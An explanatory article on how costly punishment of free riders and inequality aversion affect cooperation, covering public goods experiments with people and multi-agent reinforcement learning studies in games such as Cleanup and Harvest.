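# Punishment of defectors and the emergence of inequality aversion in groups of learning agents

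## What are defection, punishment and inequality aversion in a group of learning agents?

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by defecting, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates. Shared fisheries and irrigation works are examples. A defector, or free rider, benefits from the group's work without contributing its share, or takes too much of a shared resource. One remedy is costly punishment, in which a member gives up something of its own to make the defector worse off. Economists have studied this in human subjects for decades. Computer scientists have since given programs that learn from experience the same dilemma and the same ability to punish, to see whether they learn to use it and whether cooperation follows.

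Inequality aversion is a loss of utility when one's own payoff differs from the payoffs of others. A free rider ends up with more than the members who contribute, so anyone averse to inequality loses utility from the gap. Fining the free rider is one way to shrink that gap.

### A public goods game in numbers

The usual laboratory model of a social dilemma is the public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide, without seeing the others' choices, how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the tokens in the project by 1.6 and splits the result equally among all four players, regardless of who contributed. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran the game with these numbers on students in Zurich, and Hetzer and Sornette (2009), in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*,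 copied the numbers into a simulation of evolving agents.

A player gets back only 0.4 of a token for each token it contributes. If all four players contribute everything, the project turns 80 tokens into 128 and each player leaves with 32. If nobody contributes, each leaves with 20. If three contribute everything and one defects by keeping its 20 tokens, the project turns 60 tokens into 96. Each player receives 24 of these, so the defector leaves with 44.

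| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing all 20 | Payoff from keeping all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more tokens by keeping its tokens than by contributing them. A player that cares only about its own tokens therefore keeps them all, whatever it expects the others to do. Four such players finish with 20 each, when they could have had 32. When only the fourth player defects, it gains 12 tokens, but the three contributors lose 8 each, or 24 in total.

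In a second stage, the contributions become visible, and each player may spend tokens to reduce any other player's payoff. The impact ratio is the number of tokens the punished player loses for each token the punisher spends. Hetzer and Sornette set it at 3 to 1, based on a later Zurich experiment. A punisher who spends 4 tokens therefore reduces the defector's payoff by 12, from 44 to 32, which is what the defector would have earned by contributing. Any larger fine leaves the defector worse off than if it had contributed.

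Fehr and Gächter's 1999 design used a different scale. Each punishment point removes a tenth of the target's first-stage earnings, and points get more expensive as a punisher assigns more of them. A moderate fine takes close to 3 tokens from the target for each token the punisher spends. For example, three points from one punisher cost 4 tokens and take 13.2 from a defector who holds 44. Ten points cost 30 tokens and take all 44, which is only about 1.5 tokens for each one spent.

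The fine that removes the profit from defecting is much smaller than the fine that equalizes payoffs. After losing 12 tokens, the defector still has 32, while the contributors have 24, or 20 for the one who paid for the fine. To equalize payoffs, the three contributors would have to spend 2.5 tokens each, which takes 22.5 from the defector and leaves all four players with 21.5. The group's total is then 86, down from 116 before the fine and slightly above the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Players who dislike the gap itself therefore have a reason to fine the defector more than the 12 tokens needed for deterrence.

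### Who pays for the punishment?

If the four play only once, a self-interested player never punishes. The contributions are already in, and spending 4 tokens on a fine leaves the punisher 4 tokens poorer. The other players can work this out in advance, so the threat is empty and the game collapses into the one without punishment. (People punish anyway, even strangers they will not meet again.)

When the game is repeated, a fine can change how a defector behaves in later rounds. Call the contributors A, B and C and the defector D, and suppose that A spends 4 tokens to fine D, after which D contributes in every later round. A's payoff rises from 24 to 32 per round, so A recovers the 4 tokens after one round. B and C get the same increase without spending anything. They are second-order free riders, agents that cooperate but leave the cost of punishing to others. Punishment is therefore itself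 a public good, and each contributor is better off if one of the other two provides it. If all three leave it to the others, D keeps earning 44 per round.

*Punish or perish?*, a 2007 review by the mathematician Sigmund, describes how punishers fare in a population where successful types spread. When punishers are rare, they have trouble getting established. In the token game, a lone punisher among three defectors contributes its 20 tokens and gets 8 back, while each defector has 28. Fining each defector 12 tokens costs the punisher a total of 12, which leaves it with minus 4 and each defector with 16. Once punishers are common, they keep defectors out, but contributors who never punish do just as well when there are no defectors and better whenever one appears. These contributors can slowly multiply until too few punishers remain, and then defectors return and displace both.

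Sigmund objects to punishing non-punishers as a solution because it allows third-order free riders, who punish defectors but not the contributors who fail to punish, and the same problem recurs at each higher order. He adds that higher-order punishers are no better at establishing themselves among defectors.

### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward. It is never shown the correct action. It learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does, usually as probabilities over the possible actions. Training aims to maximize the agent's total reward over the long run, with later rewards discounted. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If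 γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now.

In the DeepMind study *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used a standard algorithm of this sort. Each agent's neural network has an actor, which produces the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its present situation. The algorithm makes an action more probable when it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less probable when it turns out worse. It trains each agent on the experience of 24 copies playing separate games at the same time.

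These agents are independent learners. Each improves its policy using only its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. But the other agents are learning too, so a policy that once earned a high reward may later earn a low one because the others have changed their policies.

Hughes and colleagues chose not to reward every agent with the group's total, mainly because doing so would assume away the question they want to answer, which is how cooperation can arise among individuals with their own interests. Agents also train badly on a group reward, because each gets credit for what its teammates do, and some then learn to do little themselves.

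A learning agent has to punish by chance before it can find out what punishment does, whereas a student who has read the instructions can calculate that a fine costs 4 tokens and guess at its effect on the defector. Punishing brings the agent an immediate loss. Any benefit comes only after the target has changed its own policy, perhaps many games later, and second-order free riders benefit as well as the punisher. The target can learn much more easily, because its loss can come straight after the offence.

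### Cleanup and Harvest

In the token game, cooperating means entering the number 20. The games in the DeepMind study are closer to simple video games. Five agents move around a grid, and each sees only the 15 by 15 squares around it. They have eight to ten actions, such as stepping, turning and firing a beam, and none of these is "cooperate" or "defect". An agent must learn to cooperate by combining many small moves. A group may therefore fail because no agent learned how to cooperate, which cannot happen to people entering numbers. Defection also takes skill. Hughes and colleagues point out that an agent used to cooperating may never switch if its clumsy early attempts at defection lose it more than defecting well would gain.

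This makes a social dilemma harder to define, since there is no payoff table to inspect. Hughes and colleagues define one by comparing two sets of policies, cooperating and defecting. Agents must do better when all cooperate than when all defect (32 against 20 in the token game), and better when all cooperate than when defectors exploit them (32 against 8). There must also be a reason to defect, which can be fear, when defecting among defectors is better than being exploited by them (20 against 8), or greed, when exploiting cooperators is better than joining them (44 against 32). The token game has both. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if, over a short enough horizon, the best policy is always a defecting one.

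To check that their grid worlds qualify, they trained agents in modified versions where some agents could not defect or could not cooperate, and then compared the agents' rewards. The comparison showed that both games qualify.

Cleanup is a public goods dilemma in which agents contribute by clearing waste from a body of water and free-ride by staying in a field to eat apples. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. The water lies away from the field but supplies it, and it steadily fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and beyond a certain level they do not grow at all. Each episode begins just past that level, so no agent can earn anything until one goes to the water and clears waste with a cleaning beam. Using the beam earns no reward, and an agent at the water misses the apples that those in the field are eating.

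Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which agents cooperate by holding back. Apples again give a reward of 1 each, but they regrow only near other apples. At each time step, an empty spot has a 5 per cent chance of growing a new apple if there are three or more apples within two steps of it, 2 per cent if there are two, 0.5 per cent if there is one, and zero if there are none. If the neighbouring apples remain, the expected waiting times are 20, 50 and 200 steps, in an episode of 1,000. An agent that eats the last apple of a patch gets its reward immediately but ends that patch for everyone until the episode is over, while an agent that leaves the apple may lose it to another agent.

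In both games every agent also carries a fining beam. When a shot hits, the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50. When it misses, neither loses anything. This impact ratio of 50 to 1 is much harsher than the token game's 3 to 1. At 50 to 1, a player in the token game could wipe out the defector's gain of 12 by giving up about a quarter of a token. The higher ratio reduces the second-order problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the shooter still loses 1 point and spends time on the chase that it could have spent eating. Nobody receives the fine, so each hit removes 51 points from the group.

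The rules also don't restrict the beam to defectors. An agent can fire at a cleaner as easily as at an idler, and punishing cooperators in this way is called antisocial punishment. It can also fire back at an agent that fined it. The beam works as a sanction against free riders only if the agents' policies use it that way.

### A formula for disliking unequal payoffs

Nearly everyone who writes a dislike of inequality into an artificial agent starts from a formula of 1999. The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that the utility of player *i* in a group of *n* is

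Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n−1) · Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n−1) · Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is the player's own payoff and the sums run over all the other players. The term with α counts only those who have more than player *i*. It expresses disadvantageous aversion, the dislike of having less than others, which one might call envy. The term with β counts only those who have less, and expresses advantageous aversion, the dislike of having more, or something like guilt. Division by n−1 keeps the two terms from growing just because the group is large. Player *i* compares itself with each of the others and is indifferent to gaps among them.

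Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that β lies between 0 and 1. A player with β equal to 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce its lead by a dollar, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence that α exceeds β as mixed.

When the defector has 44 and the three contributors have 24 each, the defector leads each of the others by 20, so its utility is 44 − 20β. Each contributor trails one player by 20 and is level with two, so its utility is 24 − 20α/3, or about 24 − 6.7α. If the defector had contributed, all four would have had 32, with no inequality to lower their utility. Defecting is therefore worse than contributing for a player whose β exceeds 0.6, since 44 − 20 × 0.6 is 32. Fehr and Schmidt prove more generally that a player contributes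 nothing, whatever the others do, if the return on a token plus β is less than 1.

Another of their results implies that, without punishment, a single player with β below 0.6 is enough to bring everyone's contributions in this game to zero in equilibrium, even if the other three feel guilt that strong. Those three might like to cooperate among themselves, but if they contributed, they would earn less than the player who does not.

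With punishment available, α becomes useful to the group, because players who hate being behind will spend tokens to reduce the defector's payoff. How much this helps depends on how many contributors punish. Suppose one contributor spends a token alone. The punisher falls to 23 and the defector to 41, so the gap between them narrows from 20 to 18. But the punisher is now also 1 behind each of the other two contributors, so its gaps still add up to 20. It has lost a token, and its utility is down by exactly 1 however large its α. If all three contributors punish together, they stay level with one another, and Fehr and Schmidt's condition for a credible punisher comes to α + β greater than 1.5. If only two of the three are willing, the sum must exceed 3. So a dislike of inequality supplies a motive to punish, but at 3 to 1 in a group of four, each punisher still depends on others to join in.

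### What makes a group "inequality-averse"?

Researchers use the phrase for three different things, and a group can have any one of them without the others.

The dislike of inequality may be a term in the reward. A designer takes the agent's payoff from the environment, subtracts the α and β terms, and lets the agent learn from what is left. Such a term is an intrinsic reward because it comes from inside the agent rather than from the environment. When a designer has built in the aversion, its presence is not a discovery, and the interesting result is how it affects the agent's behavior. Hetzer and Sornette build the aversion into the way agents adapt, with no fairness term in a utility function. An agent randomly changes its propensity to punish whenever it experiences an outcome it dislikes, for instance when it has earned less than its group's average.

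A group may also have learned to reduce inequality. In this case, each agent is rewarded only for its own apples or tokens, but its policy lowers the earnings of agents who are ahead or leaves something for agents who are behind. Evidence for this has to come from behaviour, which is easy to misread. An agent that has learned to fine defectors will also reduce inequality, because defectors tend to be richer. Distinguishing the two requires a situation in which an agent is rich without having defected. A small game from Hughes and colleagues would provide one. Two agents sit in separate rooms, one of which starts with twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room has a button that removes all the apples its neighbour has not yet collected. Pressing it gains that agent nothing and does not punish defection, since the neighbour has not defected.

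Finally there is the measured outcome. The usual yardstick is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. Hughes and colleagues report equality as one minus the Gini coefficient:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is agent *i*'s total reward over an episode and N is the number of agents. For payoffs of 44, 24, 24 and 24, the differences over all ordered pairs add up to 120, the denominator is 8 × 116 = 928, and equality is about 0.87. When all four contribute, it is 1. When all four defect, it is also 1, and it is 1 again when three contributors have fined the defector down to 21.5 and themselves with it. A perfect score is thus compatible with group totals of 128, 80 or 86, and with players who have never given a thought to one another's payoffs. The measure also goes astray when fines push rewards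 below zero. Two agents with rewards of 10 and −5 have an equality of −0.5.

The terms "inequality" and "inequity" are also used inconsistently. Hughes and colleagues use "inequity" to mean unequal payoffs, following Fehr and Schmidt, who treated equitable results as equal ones because laboratory subjects enter as equals and draw their roles at random. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013) instead defines inequality aversion as a dislike of unequal profits, whatever each person contributed, and inequity aversion as a dislike of profits out of line with contributions. In its example, one partner does 70 per cent of the work on a project, the other does 30 per cent, and each receives 50 per cent of the profits. The harder-working partner would object strongly to this split if she were averse to inequity, but not if she were averse only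 to inequality. "Contribution-based inequity aversion" is a less ambiguous name for the preference behind her objection.

In the token game, players who dislike unequal payoffs and players who dislike unequal contributions object to the same outcomes until someone is fined, because the project returns the same amount to everybody and whoever contributes less ends up with more. After the contributors fine the defector, which also lowers their own payoffs, all four players have a payoff of 21.5. A contributor who objects only to unequal payoffs is then satisfied, but one who objects to unequal contributions is not, because three players put in 20 tokens each and the fourth put in none.

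## What does punishment do in human groups, and why do people punish?

Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would punish free riders without a selfish reason, in a Zurich experiment designed to give its 112 students as little such reason as possible. Each student played ten rounds with fines and ten without. Forty of them, the partners, stayed in the same group of four throughout. The other 72, the strangers, joined a new random group every round, so a stranger who fined a free rider was very unlikely to benefit if that person later contributed more. Everyone played anonymously, and the computer listed the other players' contributions in a random order, so even partners could not track one another from round to round.

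### Contributions with and without fines

Partners and strangers both contributed far more when they could fine each other. The figures are mean contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Students | Fines possible? | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Strangers | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Partners | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Partners | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the last round without fines, 53 per cent of partners and 75 per cent of strangers contributed nothing. In the last round with fines, 82.5 per cent of partners contributed everything, while strangers' contributions ranged from nothing to everything. Partners contributed six tokens more than strangers, although the last round is the same game for both because nothing follows it. Fehr and Gächter attribute the difference to the students' experience in earlier rounds.

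Some of the students first played without fines. Their contributions jumped in the first round with fines, before anyone had imposed one. The students expected others to punish and adjusted in advance. Fehr and Gächter point out that such a jump is hard to produce with a model of selfish players who learn only from past payoffs.

Strangers punished a great deal. Fehr and Gächter counted 368 sanctions against strangers who had kept some tokens back, or about five per student over ten rounds. They counted 125 among partners, about three per student, though partners also gave each other less cause. To rule out any hope of a repeat meeting, they ran six rounds with 48 new students, none of whom met anyone twice. These students fined low contributors about as heavily as the strangers had, even in the last round. Their 2002 follow-up used a fixed impact ratio of 3 to 1, again among players who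 did not meet twice. Cooperation flourished when players could fine each other and broke down otherwise.

Players mainly punished those who contributed less than the others. A partner who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to remove about two-thirds of that player's first-stage earnings. Players who contributed more than the average received few points, regardless of how far above it they were. Punished players contributed more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases among partners and 78 per cent among strangers.

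Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, a review of the laboratory and field evidence, think it is premature to conclude that the fines made the free riders contribute more. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, so a free rider who had just seen the others contribute a lot might have contributed more even without a fine. In several two-player experiments, punishment had no additional effect once the analysis accounted for whether the partner had cooperated. Raihani and Bshary also describe an experiment by Kirchkamp and Mill in which the threat of punishment increased the number of free riders, but total contributions still rose because the conditional cooperators gave more. In that experiment, the threat seems to have worked mainly by reassuring people who were already willing to cooperate.

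### Does the group end up richer?

A fine destroys tokens, so a group can contribute more and still end up poorer. In the first round, the Zurich groups that could fine earned about 40 per cent less than those that could not. Among partners, the groups that could fine were earning more by the fourth round, but among strangers this took until the ninth. By the last round, their advantage was about 20 per cent among partners and 10 per cent among strangers.

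Whether punishment raises a group's net earnings therefore depends on how long the group stays together. In 2008 Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds, and found that punishment raised net earnings only in the longer games. Few experiments run that long. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) cites a count of 237 public goods games without punishment, of which only three lasted more than 30 rounds. Its own 40-round experiment compared fines with ratings of disapproval that cost the target nothing. The ratings sustained cooperation less well than the fines, as one would expect if players gradually learn that they can ignore the ratings.

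Punishment may also benefit the group but leave the punisher worse off. In another 2008 experiment, Dreber and colleagues had pairs of people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of a social dilemma, with costly punishment as a third option. The players who punished most earned the least. This is the second-order problem in humans, and it gets worse when the target can retaliate. Nikiforakis used Fehr and Gächter's design but let players fine those who had fined them. Contributions then declined steadily towards zero among both partners and strangers, about as fast as they do without punishment. Raihani and Bshary observe that most of the experiments with encouraging results protect punishers from retaliation, either by hiding their identities or by reshuffling the groups. Agents in Cleanup and Harvest do not have these protections.

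How well punishment sustains contributions also depends on the price of punishing. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) reports an experiment in which successive generations of participants replaced one another in groups of ten. Contributions stayed high when punishing cost 1 cent, but had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations when it cost 5 cents.

### When people punish cooperators

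Most of the early results came from students in the United States and western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same version of the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with fines and ten without. The impact ratio was 3 to 1, and nobody learned who had fined them. The table gives mean contributions out of 20 tokens for half the cities.

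| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without fines, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. When fines became available, the Boston students nearly doubled their contributions, while the Muscat students contributed about the same as before. In five of the 16 cities, the effect of fines was too small to distinguish from chance.

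The cities differed little in how harshly students fined free riders, but a great deal in antisocial punishment. Students in Boston and Melbourne rarely fined people who had contributed as much as they had or more, while students in some other cities fined such people as heavily as they fined free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). Comparing individual groups, Herrmann and colleagues found that each additional point of antisocial punishment went with contributions 2.2 tokens lower, or 1.3 after allowing for differences between cities. Each additional point against free riders went with contributions only about 0.5 tokens higher.

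Their definition of antisocial punishment covers any fine on someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher, even when both contributed nothing. Still, much of this behaviour looks like revenge. Students who were fined in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They could not know who had fined them, but the high contributors were the obvious suspects.

Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people are readier to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These correlations don't establish the direction of causation. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reports an experiment that varied the share of cooperators directly and found more antisocial punishment when cooperation was high, the reverse of the pattern across countries. The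 two results could both hold if antisocial punishment, whatever its cause, lowers cooperation in the societies where it is common.

Punishing low contributors can also do harm when contributions hurt the group. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) included a version of the game in which every contribution left the group as a whole poorer. Players contributed 3.4 units per round when they could punish one another, compared with 0.7 when they could not. Across the experiment, high contributors did most of the punishing.

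Models based on these experiments tend to include only the simpler part of the results. Hetzer and Sornette, for example, fit their evolving agents to data from Zurich and Boston, but let each agent fine only those who contributed less than it did.

### Dislike of inequality or retaliation?

The public goods game is poorly suited to finding out why people punish, because anger, a wish to deter and a dislike of inequality would all lead people to punish the free rider. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other students how angry they would be with a member who contributed 2 when they themselves had contributed 16. The average answer was 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, and it dropped to 3.8 when they imagined having contributed only 5. But the payoff gap between the two members also shrinks, from 14 to 3, so the answers fit resentment of free riding and resentment of inequality equally well.

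In 2007 Dawes and colleagues ran an experiment in which nobody could contribute or defect, so there was no behaviour to deter. A computer gave each player a random income and showed everyone what the others had received. Players could then pay 1 unit to reduce someone else's income by 3, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round. Most participants paid to do this at least once, and they mostly chose people with high incomes. This is the closest experiment in the human literature to the test that the two-room apple game offers for learning agents.

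In a 2012 experiment by Raihani and McAuliffe, one player could steal a fixed amount from another. The players' starting amounts varied, so that after stealing the thief was still poorer than the victim, level with the victim, or richer. Victims punished mainly when the thief ended up richer, and the loss alone did not prompt them to punish.

Envy may explain some punishment that looks public-spirited. In the experiments in *Do humans really punish altruistically*, victims of unfair treatment punished, but people who only witnessed it did not. The witnesses envied the unfair person's earnings but felt little moral anger on the victim's behalf. Some earlier studies had found that witnesses do punish, but the paper suggests that those witnesses had misjudged how they would feel in a real case.

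A 2005 experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher also gives evidence that a dislike of inequality cannot be the whole motive. In some cases, punishing could not reduce inequality between the punisher and the target. Suppose a cooperator has 20 tokens and a defector has 40. If each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the defector, spending 5 leaves them with 15 and 25, and the gap narrows from 20 to 10. If each token takes only 1, they are left with 15 and 35, and the gap is still 20. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a punisher in such a pair loses 5 tokens and gains nothing in return, however large its α. Yet cooperators still punished when they could not change the gap. Defectors stopped punishing in that case, though they had otherwise punished cooperators and other defectors about equally.

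The cooperators in that experiment seem to have wanted to retaliate. This need not contradict the stealing experiment, because a defector who exploits a cooperator ends up richer than the cooperator. Being worse off than the offender may make people angry enough to punish, even if they punish to hurt the offender and not to close the gap. An α term in an agent's reward captures only part of this.

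The defectors' behaviour suggests rivalry. Raihani and Bshary argue that people often use punishment to compete, because at 3 to 1 it is a cheap way to move up relative to someone else, whatever that person has done. Antisocial punishment is very rare at 1 to 1, where punishing does not improve the punisher's relative position. In an experiment by Raihani and Bone, people preferred to punish just enough to make payoffs equal. When they could not, they frequently chose the harshest punishment on offer and put themselves as far ahead as possible, which someone who disliked being ahead as well as behind would not do.

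Weber et al. (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, found that free riders punished just as much as cooperators in a game played once. This undermines the idea that a single type of person, motivated by fairness, both contributes and punishes. It is less of a problem for explanations based on envy. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a person with a high α and a β near zero dislikes having less than others but hardly minds having more, so they would free ride and still resent anyone who was doing better.

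Deterrence plays some part, but many people punish even when they can't deter anyone. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014), people paid to punish targets who would never find out. Fudenberg and Pathak kept players from learning of their fines until the game was over, and Hetzer and Sornette note that the amount of punishment did not differ significantly from the ordinary game. These experiments don't separate a wish for revenge from a wish to narrow the gap in payoffs, because a secret fine can satisfy either. However, Raihani and Bshary cite a two-player helping game in which people punished more when future partners would hear of it, and those partners were then more likely to cooperate with the punishers.

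How well punishment works also depends on what people think motivates the punisher. In the first experiment of *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025), with 950 participants, one player could keep $20 or split it equally with another, and in most conditions an outsider could then take $5 or $10 from that player. Offering the outsider a bonus for punishing made cooperation less common. Players had reason to expect that an outsider who could earn a bonus would punish them whether or not they split the money.

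### Is costly punishment a product of the laboratory?

The philosopher of economics Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that we can learn something about people's attitudes from the experiments, but little about how cooperation survives outside the laboratory. On his reading, field researchers had found hardly any groups that keep free riders in line through individual members who accept a personal loss to punish them. A laboratory subject who resents a free rider can fine that person, contribute less or do nothing. In ordinary life, people can usually respond at less loss to themselves. Raihani and Bshary give the examples of no longer helping the offender, leaving, expelling the offender from the group, and making sure that the victim gets compensation. They add that people in small-scale societies are generally less willing to punish than Western students, even in the same games, and that third-party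 punishment in particular is less common there.

The main counterexample comes from Mathew and Boyd's fieldwork among the Turkana, semi-nomadic herders in northern Kenya. Turkana men who stay away from a battle with a neighbouring group, or act cowardly in it, risk a beating from men of their own age. Raihani and Bshary accept that this is punishment but doubt that it explains why men fight. Raiders can take resources for themselves and improve their standing and marriage prospects, and nobody has compared the Turkana with a similar people who do not punish.

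Punishment can be rare in the field and still sustain cooperation, because people seldom have to carry out a threat that everyone believes. The Zurich students punished much more in the early rounds than later, and an observer who watched only the last few rounds would have seen high contributions and few fines. Guala's critics still need to show that cooperation in the field would be lower without the threat.

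Meta-analyses support the claim that punishment increases cooperation more firmly for laboratory experiments than for settings outside the laboratory. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* (2025), a review of research on shared resources, cites two meta-analyses in which punishments or rewards increased cooperation. An earlier meta-analysis, by Balliet and Van Lange, covered punishment experiments in 18 societies and found larger effects where people trust one another more. Raihani and Bshary note that this earlier meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias, which would make the average effect look larger than it is.

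The most direct field evidence comes from *Testing evolutionary theories of human cooperation via meta-analysis of microfinance repayment* (Foster, Postma and colleagues, 2026), which studied loans for which a group of borrowers is jointly liable. These loans create a social dilemma with real money, because a borrower who defaults leaves the others to pay. The meta-analysis used 73 published estimates to compare how strongly repayment was associated with measures of kinship, reciprocity, partner choice and punishment. Measures of punishment had the strongest positive association. However, the estimates varied widely between studies, and the association could arise partly because groups that threaten defaulters also choose their members more carefully.

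## Do self-interested agents learn to punish defectors?

People will pay to punish a free rider even when they gain nothing from it. An agent that learns only from its own reward starts without anger or envy, so it keeps punishing only if doing so raises its reward. In most experiments with such agents, punishing doesn't raise their reward unless the designer has arranged for it to.

### Why a learner gives up punishing

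Many of the agents in this research use Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it picks an action at random, so that it keeps exploring. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

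Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it has reached, and the maximum is taken over the actions *a*′ available there. The discount factor is γ, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose contributor A in the token game is a Q-learner with a discount factor γ of 0.9, and D defects in every round. Without fining D, A earns 24 tokens per round, which gives a discounted total of 24/(1 − 0.9) = 240. If A spends 4 tokens on a fine and D goes on defecting, A keeps 20 tokens this round and faces the same situation in the next, so the total is 20 + 0.9 × 240 = 236. Each trial moves A's estimates of the two totals towards this difference of 4 tokens, and A learns to stop fining D.

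Suppose the fines do change D's policy, but only a thousand rounds later. A then earns 32 per round, worth 320 in the long run. A earns this whether or not it fined D in the previous round, so the update credits the improvement to the new situation rather than to the fines that caused it.

A would get the credit for D's contribution if D reacted to the fine at once. If D contributed for just one round after each fine, A would pay 4 tokens and earn 8 more in the next round, worth 7.2 after discounting. But D can learn to react this way only if other agents already punish consistently, and they have no reason to punish until D reacts.

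*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty for agents that can reward one another for cooperating. In the two-player version of its Escape Room game, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and collect 10. The agent at the door could give the other 2 points for pulling the lever and still gain 8. However, ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes reward within a single episode, and the recipient usually takes many episodes to change its behaviour, so the giver may get no feedback on whether its incentive worked.

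### Five agents and a prisoner's dilemma

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, tested the effect of fines. Five agents play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each agent has up to three neural networks, all trained by Q-learning: one chooses a partner, one decides whether to cooperate, and one decides whether to punish. An episode is ten rounds with the same partner, and each round is a game followed by a chance to punish. Under direct punishment, each player may punish its own partner. Under third-party punishment, two agents from outside the pair each judge one of the players. A third set-up allows both. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each set-up for 2,000 episodes, with and without partner choice, and repeated every run 20 times.

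Each agent also has a public reputation. An agent gains 1 point for cooperating and 2 for punishing a defector, and loses 1 for defecting and 3 for punishing a cooperator. With partner choice, each agent looks at these reputations at the start of an episode and picks its partner, who cannot refuse. Popular agents therefore play more games, and a punisher might recover its losses by playing more games.

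Punishing takes 10 points of reward from the punisher and 3 from the target. If the target has defected, the environment gives the punisher a bounty of 7 points in one version of the experiment and 12 in the other.

| Event | Punisher | Target | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a defector, bounty of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Punishing a defector, bounty of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Punishing a cooperator, either version | −10 | −3 | −13 |

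With the smaller bounty, agents in all six set-ups failed to learn to punish and ended up defecting, but with the larger bounty, agents in all six learned to cooperate. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation and partner choice are not enough to solve the second-order problem for this kind of learner.

The design helps explain why reputation did not sustain punishment. The punishment network receives only the two players' moves in the last game, not its own agent's reputation. Any benefit from a better reputation comes in a later episode, through other agents' choice of partners. Under direct punishment, the network that decides whether to cooperate likewise receives both players' previous moves but not whether anyone has fined its agent. A target therefore cannot respond to a fine in the next round, and has to learn over many games that defecting earns less than it used to.

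The fines were also weak. Even after the 7-point bounty, the impact ratio was only 1 to 1, whereas most of the human experiments used 3 to 1. A harsher fine would have taught defectors faster, but it would not have changed the punisher's loss of 3, and the punishers were the first to fail to learn.

The bounty idea comes from a study by Köster and colleagues in which agents earned rewards for punishing those who broke a rule about berries. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the bounty to societies that let whoever enforces the law take the offender's property. The comparison is loose, because the defector loses only 3 points and the rest of the bounty comes from the environment. The environment's rules also determine who counts as a defector, and rewards depend on that classification. An agent in this game can therefore learn to punish by learning which punishments earn bounties, without any interest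 in how they affect the defector.

### How the paid punishers learned

Agents in the groups with direct punishment and the larger bounty at first punished almost indiscriminately. They punished more than the agents in any other set-up, and for roughly the first 185 episodes a smaller share of their punishments fell on defectors. Total reward declined. Dasgupta and Musolesi think the fines on cooperators discouraged agents from learning to cooperate.

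From about episode 140, the agents began to punish defectors more selectively. Defectors were common, so agents had many chances to learn which targets brought a bounty. By about episode 265, practically all punishment fell on defectors. Cooperation began to rise quickly only at around episode 350. This order makes sense, because fines give agents no incentive to cooperate if cooperators are fined as often as defectors.

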